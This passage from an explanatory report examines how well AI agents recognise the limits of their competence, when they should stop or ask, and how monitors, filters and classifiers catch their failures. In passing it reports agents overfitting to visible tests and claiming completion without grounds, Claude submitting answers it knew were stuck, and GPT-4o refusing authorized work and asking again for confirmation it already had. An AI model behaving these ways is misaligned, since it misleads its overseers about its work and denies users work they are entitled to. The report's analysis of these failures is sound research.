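The private scores have a margin of error of about ±6 points. Morph also lists much steeper drops for older models, such as GPT-5's fall from 41.8% to 14.9%, but these compare scores from different test conditions. GPT-5's 41.8% public score comes from a run that allowed many more steps than the run that gave its 23.1% public score, so the higher step limit probably explains most of the apparent fall.

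Private tasks might be harder, which would lower scores even for an agent that knew the code well. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. The best agent completed 19.25% of its recent tasks, compared with 43.2% on the older SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Among the recent tasks, the best agent completed 22.96% of those from repositories (project codebases) that the older benchmark had also used, and 18.89% of those from other repositories. The other repositories had less than a third as much code, so if size determined difficulty, their tasks should have been easier. The gap is only four points, but it is consistent with agents doing better on familiar code.

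Models may also have seen a benchmark's answers. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because exposure during training had increasingly contaminated the benchmark. High scores on well-known code can therefore overstate how well an agent will do on a company's own code. In *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), the best of 22 combinations of agent and model completed six of 50 mobile app development tasks.

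Agents' success varies widely between websites, and a site's fame is a poor guide to it. Among sites with at least nine tasks, the agent in *WebOperator* (2025) completed 78% of tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary and 75% on Google Search, but 44% on Google Maps and 30% on ESPN. *GTA* (2026) found moderate success on MusicBrainz, a volunteer-run music database, and much less on the sportswear brand Under Armour's site. It also found that agents had moderate success on CVS Health's site alone, but completed only 4.2% of tasks that also required Drugs.com.

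Few studies compare an agent's performance on sites it trained on with its performance on new ones. In *Think, Act, Learn* (2025), a small study, an agent completed 68.9% of tasks on websites and desktop programs it had not trained on, a lower rate than on those it had. A simpler agent that had only learned to imitate recorded actions completed 42.1%, so the size of the drop depends partly on how an agent learned.

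### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. If an agent gives itself an 80% chance on each of 50 tasks and completes 40 of them, it is well calibrated on those tasks. If it completes 20, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

Researchers often summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on each of 60 tasks and completes 30, and is 60% confident on each of another 40 and completes 16. The gaps are 40 and 20 points, so the error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32 points.

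An agent can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, an ability called discrimination. The agent in this example completes 46 of its 100 tasks. If it had estimated a 46% chance of success for every task, its calibration error would have been zero, but its estimates would not have helped in deciding where to stop. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUROC, here comparing successes with failures instead of familiar images with unfamiliar ones. The agent's actual estimates of 90% and 60% give an AUROC of about 55%, barely better than guessing.

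A company can correct an agent's consistent overconfidence by adjusting its confidence estimates to match past results. The adjustment keeps the tasks ranked in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination, which the agent needs to recognize a codebase where it is likely to fail.

### Agents' predictions of their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than random at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

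In their next experiment, each model received nine offers of work in turn, earning $1 for each task it accepted and completed and losing $1 for each it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could complete half of them. Accepting everything would therefore break even on average, while a model with perfect knowledge of itself would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as often as before and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet made money by becoming more cautious and turning down the offers it rated lowest, though it got no better at telling which tasks it could complete. Even the models that learned to decline more offers kept overestimating their success after repeated failures.

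The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. This suggests that an agent that takes on too much overestimates its chances of success, and that better estimates would improve its decisions without separate training in caution.

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, asking for a new confidence estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed, so their discrimination between the two improved early and then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly.

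Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar study on 100 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro*, where success was much less common. For each model, a second copy estimated the chance that the first would succeed. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change) and was asked either to assess it or to look for bugs. Each cell gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in parentheses.

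| Moment of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% (62%) | 99% (53%) | 64% (64%) |
| Three-quarters through | 47% (53%) | 67% (64%) | 17% (52%) |
| Reviewing the patch | 73% (58%) | 77% (51%) | 61% (55%) |
| Hunting for bugs in the patch | 61% (55%) | 62% (57%) | 47% (64%) |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The estimates made before starting discriminated slightly better than the ordinary reviews for all three models, although the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that they arise because a finished patch looks convincing. For a task involving the dark-mode settings of the browser qutebrowser, the estimate before starting was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a Chromium setting and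 had no reference to check. Gaps like this make code unfamiliar. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it did so by lowering all estimates by about the same amount. A simple statistical adjustment of the ordinary reviews cut the calibration error much further, to 1 point compared with 30.

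Claude's average estimate fell to 17% as the work went on, but the drop did not signal failure. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, and by slightly more in the runs that succeeded. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the Sonnet models' confidence rose, so the direction probably depends on the model, the difficulty of the tasks and the wording of the question. In both studies, Claude models' later estimates distinguished successes from failures less well than their earlier ones.

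Neither study compared agents with human programmers. Barkan and colleagues cite research on trivia questions in which models told their correct answers from their incorrect ones about as well as people did, or better, so overconfidence may not be a reason to prefer a person's guess. But a programmer usually knows when a codebase is unfamiliar and can ask a colleague about it.

### Using a separate model to select the work

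A company can filter an agent's work without relying on the agent's opinion of itself. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested at Google, that filters a repair agent's work twice. The agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs that people had reported in Google's code. On average, 11% of attempts succeeded, and 27% of the bugs had at least one successful attempt.

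The first filter decides whether the agent should try to fix a bug. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report, a description of the agent's tools and five guidelines, such as checking whether the report points to a precise place in the code. It must answer "success" or "failure". The filter rejects the bug if the model assigns the word "success" a probability below 50%. These probabilities need not be calibrated, as long as the agent succeeds more often on bugs with higher scores.

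This step raised the success rate of an attempt to 21%. The published rates imply that the filter rejected about 106 of the 127 bugs the agent never fixed, but also about 30 of the 47 it could fix. That may be worthwhile for a company that wants to save its engineers' time, but it is less attractive for one with a long list of bugs and nobody to fix them.

The other filter judges finished patches, first rejecting any that break the build or existing tests. A model then uses the bug report and the original files to describe what a correct fix would do, and another call to the model compares the patch with that description. The reviewing model approved 64% of bad patches without the description and 28% with it.

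| Patches shown to engineers | Bugs remaining | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 11% |
| Selected bugs, patches approved by the reviewer | 33 | 29% |
| Selected bugs, top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% |
| Selected bugs, top tenth of patches by score | 12 | 53% |

The filters worked better together than alone. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a patch is more easily persuaded.

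Kaddour and colleagues' results only partly support this. All three models were slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures when reviewing a patch, but only GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence increased.

Google's first filter mostly detects whether a bug report is clear and specific. It is not given the codebase, so it does not measure familiarity. The reports it accepted averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those it rejected, and mentioned more names from the code. The filter would probably accept a well-written report about an unfamiliar part of the code and reject a vague report about an easy bug.

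A separate model can also share the agent's mistakes. One report asked for a change in how an app displayed numbers in a particular case, but the agent changed the display everywhere. The reviewer approved the patch because the description of a correct fix had also missed the restriction. A judge from another company isn't necessarily better. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini models judge each other's patches, and both remained overconfident.

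### Other signals

The repository itself is a signal that a company can use before any work starts. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, every model completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models completed over half in others. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests that agents opened in public projects, and measured how long each waited before someone merged or closed it. The share of the variation that lies between repositories is

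*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

where *τ*² is the variance between repositories and *σ*² is the variance among pull requests within one. Across 392 repositories the share was 0.39, after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and visible features of the repository such as its popularity and main language. The variance between repositories was also 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's.

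A list of a repository's visible features therefore leaves out much of what sets it apart, and a company learns the rest only from experience with it. The company has no such experience with a repository the agent has never worked in, so it should start with a wider range of uncertainty there. Waiting time also depends on how quickly the maintainers respond, not just on the quality of the agent's work, although Russo found a similar pattern for rejections.

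*Agent psychometrics* (2026) borrows a method from exam design to predict success on tasks that an agent has not attempted. It estimates the agent's ability *a* and the task's difficulty *d* from their features. In the simplest form of the model, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*d* − *a*))

An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at a task of difficulty 3. This simple form gives each agent a single ability score, so it can't represent an agent knowing some codebases better than others. It would not predict that GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on public code but trailed it on private code, though the private scores are close enough that the reversal could be due to chance.

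Lack of progress during a task can reveal some kinds of failure but not others. On *SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop in 101 of its 533 failures, which a program could detect by counting repeated actions. Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck in a loop in 6 of its 689 failures. In about three-quarters of its failures, it submitted a patch, most often one that ran but was wrong, and the pace of its work would not have revealed the problem.

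Test results are better evidence because they come from running the code, but they are still far from proof. Google examined 50 bugs, each with a test that reproduced the fault, and a human reviewer found on average only half of the patches that passed the test acceptable. Tests that an agent has already seen are weaker evidence. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and graded the results on hidden cases. The failures included overfitting to the visible cases and unsupported claims of completion.

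Checking whether repeated runs agree takes several times as much compute as a single run, and it is most useful when the mistakes are random. If five runs produce five different patches, the agent probably doesn't understand the problem well. If all five agree, they may share the same mistake. For example, five attempts at the double-charge bug might all add the same irrelevant check. Kaddour and colleagues found similar shared mistakes across models. Before the work began, GPT, Gemini and Claude agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

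For code, it is probably best to use the repository's record and a lightweight filter to decide what to attempt, then tests to decide what to keep. An agent on a website often has no equivalent of a test. After it submits a form, the confirmation page may be the only evidence of success, and that page can appear even if the agent made the wrong booking.

### No direct test of recognition

No published study appears to have tested directly whether an agent recognizes that a website or codebase is new to it. The studies of self-prediction mix familiar and unfamiliar repositories, and the studies of private code measure success without collecting the agent's own estimates of it. A direct test would give an agent equally difficult tasks in familiar and unfamiliar websites or codebases and have it estimate its chance of success before starting each one. GPT-5.4's success fell by about 16 points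 on private code, and an agent that recognized the change would lower its estimates by about as much.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) comes closest for websites. It trains a monitor to predict from an agent's visible actions whether a run will fail. A monitor trained on four categories of site, such as health services and travel, did almost exactly as well on a fifth category as one trained on that category, with a difference in AUROC of 0.0005. This suggests that failing runs look alike on different kinds of site. But the sites were new to the monitor, not necessarily to the agent, so the result doesn't show whether the agent recognizes an unfamiliar site. A monitor of this kind also needs to observe some actions before it can predict failure, and by then the agent may have changed something.

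In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. If an agent's self-knowledge weakens in the same way, it will be least reliable in an unfamiliar codebase, where the agent needs it most.

### Whether more capable models will remove the problem

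Agents now fail much less often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from completing 23.3% of *SWE-Bench Pro*'s public tasks to 80.3% in eight months, and Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. OpenAI also found that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests check for details that the instructions omit, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The best score on the private tasks also rose, from 17.8% in 2025 to 51.5% in 2026, although some of the gain came from better software around the models. Agents may well work reliably now in codebases they couldn't handle last year.

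An agent can become reliable on a wider range of tasks without getting better at recognizing where that range ends. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success on every task is badly overconfident if it completes 35% of them. If a new version gives the same estimates and completes 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but it still gives no warning before the 10% of tasks it fails.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are better at recognizing their limits. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did not discriminate better. The Claude family was the exception. Its overconfidence fell and its discrimination appeared to improve, though most Claude models still trailed several Llama and GPT models. On the longer tasks, reasoning models did no better than the others, and overconfidence fell substantially only in GPT-4o, the weakest model tested. The newest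 models are better at abandoning infeasible tasks, which suggests that some kinds of recognition can improve. But both studies of self-prediction used models that predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't establish how well current agents recognize their limits.

People also respond to better agents by checking them less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's code and 35% are correct. Engineers review every change and catch 80% of the 650 bad ones, so 130 get through. A better agent gets 90% right, and the engineers now review only one change in five. They still catch 80% of the bad changes they review, but that is only 16 of the 100, so 84 get through. The agent makes less than a sixth as many mistakes, yet the number that reach customers falls by only about a third. If the agent could pick out the fifth of its changes most likely to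 be wrong, the same amount of reviewing would catch far more mistakes.

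## When to stop and what state to stop in

A car or software agent that recognizes its limits still has to decide whether to stop, and stopping can cause problems. A needless handover wastes someone's time, and a car that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance.

### A rule for stopping

Let *p* be the chance that an agent completes a task correctly, *H* the cost of handing the task to a person, and *F* the cost of a failure that nobody notices in time. If success costs nothing, continuing costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and handing over costs *H*. Continuing is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *H*, which means

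*p* > 1 − *H*/*F*

Suppose a handover takes $10 of an employee's time and a wrong refund costs the company $100. The agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 0.9. If an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.99. An agent that is 95% likely to succeed should therefore continue in the first case and hand over in the second.

The rule assumes that the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. With a threshold of 0.9, the badly overconfident Gemini 3 Pro in Kaddour and colleagues' study would probably have attempted almost everything. It failed 78% of the tasks, so that would have cost an average of $78 a task, compared with $10 for handing over.

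It also assumes that the person gets the task right. If the person prevents only a share *c* of the failures that would otherwise happen, the threshold becomes 1 − *H*/(*cF*). When *c* is one half, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because a handover prevents fewer failures.

*F* is the cost of an unnoticed failure, but many failures are noticed. If tests catch 80% of failures and each caught failure costs $20, the average failure costs 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $100 = $36, and the threshold drops to 0.72. Better downstream checks therefore justify giving the same agent more autonomy.

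Finally, the rule treats *H* as fixed, but *H* is higher when the agent has already changed something, or when many agents or cars request a handover at once.

### When most alarms are false

An agent rarely has the value of *p* and often has only a detector that flags some tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks lie outside the agent's reliable range, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. It stops the agent 45 times correctly and 95 times needlessly, so only 32% of the 140 stops are right.

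The table compares this case with one in which only five tasks lie outside the reliable range. It uses the costs of $10 and $100 and the assumption that the agent fails every task outside the range and completes every task inside it.

| | 50 of 1,000 tasks outside | 5 of 1,000 tasks outside |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stops | 45 | 4.5 |
| Needless stops | 95 | 99.5 |
| Share of stops that are right | 32% | 4% |
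| Total cost with the detector | $1,900 | $1,090 |
| Total cost without it | $5,000 | $500 |

The detector is worth having in the first case, even though two-thirds of its alarms are false, but it more than doubles the cost in the second. The stopping rule gives the same answers, since a flagged task has a 68% chance of success in the first case and a 96% chance in the second, and the threshold is 90%. A company that improves its agent should therefore expect an old detector to become a nuisance, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

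### Robotaxis that stopped in the way

The harm a stop can cause depends on where it happens and who else it affects. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the car should have stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a crash.

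On December 20, 2025, a power outage cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and stopping to ask caused trouble because the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

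*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the fullest account of the consequences. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the outage area stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases, so someone had to retrieve it in up to 64. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew's route to a working fire, and a bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage.

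Each request may have been reasonable for a single car, but too many came at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, and 25 requests arrive each minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. *H* has grown from a brief delay to a blocked street, and a car with this information should have been willing to proceed at a four-way stop with a lower chance of being right.

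Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". To reduce the number of requests, Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage so that cars at dark signals need not contact remote staff, one of its managers told ABC7 News in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This addresses power cuts, but an earthquake could cause a different surge of requests and also cut the wireless network, leaving remote staff unable to answer.

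In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that J3016 should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He would arguably classify a car as Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not. His proposal has the merit of counting harm to people outside the car, but it would be hard to apply to a car with a failed motor, which may have nowhere better to stop.

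Flooding caused a smaller version of the same problem on November 18, 2026. A Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several others caused traffic jams on flooded streets before Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping was better than driving into the water, as the car in San Antonio had done in April. But the cars recognized the danger only at the water's edge, where there was no good place to stop.

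Five days later, Waymo paused Bay Area rides before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A stop is usually cheapest when it is planned before the trip begins. Waymo lost fares on streets that may have stayed dry, but its cars could wait off the road.

### What a safe stop looks like for software

A software agent can also cause problems by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new system and finds at record 200 that its instructions contradict each other. If it halts there, 199 customers are in the new system and 301 are in the old one, and an employee who opens either system sees an incomplete list.

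The agent should leave no half-finished changes that anything else depends on. It can finish the current unit of work, undo it, or keep it somewhere separate. Database transactions apply a group of changes all together or not at all. A coding agent can leave unfinished work on a separate branch, and an email agent can leave a draft.

An agent that pauses should leave a record of what it did, because otherwise a deliberate pause looks the same as a crash. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what the record should contain: the time, the tool call that the agent held back, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery step and its outcome.

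An agent that stops to ask for information should say exactly what it needs. "Two employees are called Sarah. Which one gets the bonus, and how much?" lets the work resume after one reply, whereas "I need more information" doesn't tell the user what to supply. When a person has to take over entirely, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that the agent report what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what the person needs to decide.

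Someone also has to be there to read the system's message. San Francisco's dispatchers had a hotline and still waited up to 53 minutes. If an agent asks for approval at 3 a.m. and no one answers, it should by default leave things as they are and release anything it has locked, such as a file that colleagues can't edit while the agent holds it.

### Checkpoints and the order of steps

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that it can return to. If the agent moving customer records saves one after every 50 records, it loses at most the last batch when a problem occurs at record 200. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent checkpoint may still contain a document that failed validation, or a plan whose assumptions are out of date. The agent therefore needs to check which checkpoint is still valid, because returning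 to the latest one may restore the mistake.

A checkpoint also can't undo effects outside the agent's own system. If the agent has emailed 199 customers about the move, restoring its files won't recall the emails, and an agent that has lost its memory of sending them may send them again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, therefore keeps the audit history and the record of outside effects when it restores an earlier state.

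Some actions that affect the outside world have a remedy, such as a refund for a payment, but few remedies restore everything. The customer may have paid an overdraft fee before the refund arrived. Reversibility is better judged by how hard an action is to undo, which can increase with time. A company can often cancel a shipment within the hour but not after the truck has left.

Because of these costs, the order of steps matters. If an agent cancels a flight too early, handing over might cost $60 instead of $10, because someone has to find a seat urgently, so the stopping threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The agent is then right to continue with even odds of success, but only because cancelling early made handing over more expensive.

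Liu and colleagues sort the 541 tools in their simulated environments into three kinds: 246 that only look things up, 119 that verify something without changing it, and 176 that commit a change. An agent that does as much lookup and verification as it can before committing its first change will find many obstacles while it can still stop with nothing to undo.

Checking a task first can cost much less than continuing or handing over without a check. Suppose a $1 check reveals for certain whether a task will succeed. With a 90% chance of success, continuing and handing over each cost $10 on average. Checking every task and handing over only the bad ones costs an average of $1 + 0.1 × $10 = $2. Real checks are less certain, and conditions can change between the check and the action, as when another traveler takes the seat the agent was about to book. Holding the seat for a few minutes, where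 the service allows it, removes most of the risk of such a change.

### Telling agents that they may quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents stop more often when given permission. The study ran 12 models through 144 scenarios in which a harmless request left out something important. One request was to give "Alice Smith" delivery access to a house, without saying which Alice Smith. A language model simulated the tools, including bank accounts and door locks, and another scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

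On average, merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17, while requiring it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results varied widely by model, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85.

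The small loss of helpfulness is only limited evidence that quitting does little harm. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. The scenarios were also built to go wrong, so an agent that quits 72% of them may be right nearly every time, but the experiment included no ordinary tasks on which quitting would have been a mistake.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 120 hazardous scenarios in personnel and server administration, along with 24 matched ones in which the user had supplied the missing information or permission. They compared agents with no special instructions, agents with a safety policy in the prompt, and agents whose tool calls had to pass a check written in ordinary code. The check confirms that the required fields are present, reads the current state up to five times at half-second intervals, and uses a separate model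 to judge whether the user has authorized the action.

Each cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios that the agent stopped, then the share of authorized ones that it completed.

| Model | No instructions | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
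| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one of 24 authorized tasks and kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The checkpoint did better on both measures for every model except Llama, which completed fewer authorized tasks with it. The test favors the checkpoint, though, because the same three kinds of gap define both the scenarios and the checks. With only 24 authorized tasks, each one changes the score by about four percentage points.

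Hazards also made up 83% of the scenarios. GPT-4o's results with the checkpoint are close to those of the detector in the base-rate example, with 90% caught and 8% false alarms. If only 5% of an agent's real work were hazardous, about 36% of its stops would be right with GPT-4o's figures, and about one in six with Llama's.

### Asking the right question in time

An agent that lacks information can sometimes complete a task by asking a good question instead of quitting. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agent can question a simulated colleague, which answers only questions about the gaps. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision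 is the share of its questions that concerned a gap. The table gives results for the 150 database tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

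No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know enough common programming practice to make a confident guess, which was wrong for the task.

The drop is steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a task only about 14% of the time. Precision may also look worse than it was, since a sensible question about anything except a listed gap counted as irrelevant. Low recall is harder to attribute to the scoring, because the GPT models asked few questions and went straight to work.

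Without access to the database, Claude found only 11% of the gaps, because most become visible only once the work has begun. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of them. As in Liu and colleagues' tests, noticing a problem was not always enough. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming, and one trained only on programming improved on database tasks, which suggests that the models learned something general about when to ask.

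Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by vague or incomplete requests (13%), missing credentials or access (12%), and the need for approval before an action (11%). Claude itself made these classifications.

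These figures count stops but don't measure whether each stop was warranted, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. HiL-Bench suggests that both happen, since even the best-targeted questions were off target almost half the time.

### The cost of needless questions

Needless questions waste time and make people worse at answering the ones that matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high rate is expected. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17%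 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An agent should stop to ask much less often when the reviewer is tired and prevents only 13.6% of failures. If asking costs $10 and a failure costs $100, the probability of success below which the agent should ask falls from 0.9 to about 0.26, so it should ask only when it expects to fail at least about three times in four.

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has made it the default for most individual and team users. Anthropic ran the study itself, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, so readers can't work out what share of its blocks are justified. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for each approval.

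A company could instead have its agent ask only before actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's earlier study, 0.8% of actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, so an agent that made 1,000 tool calls would ask roughly eight times. Asking less often won't by itself make people read the questions, since the testers caught little even early on. What the agent asks about may matter more. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% when the agent presented a whole plan.
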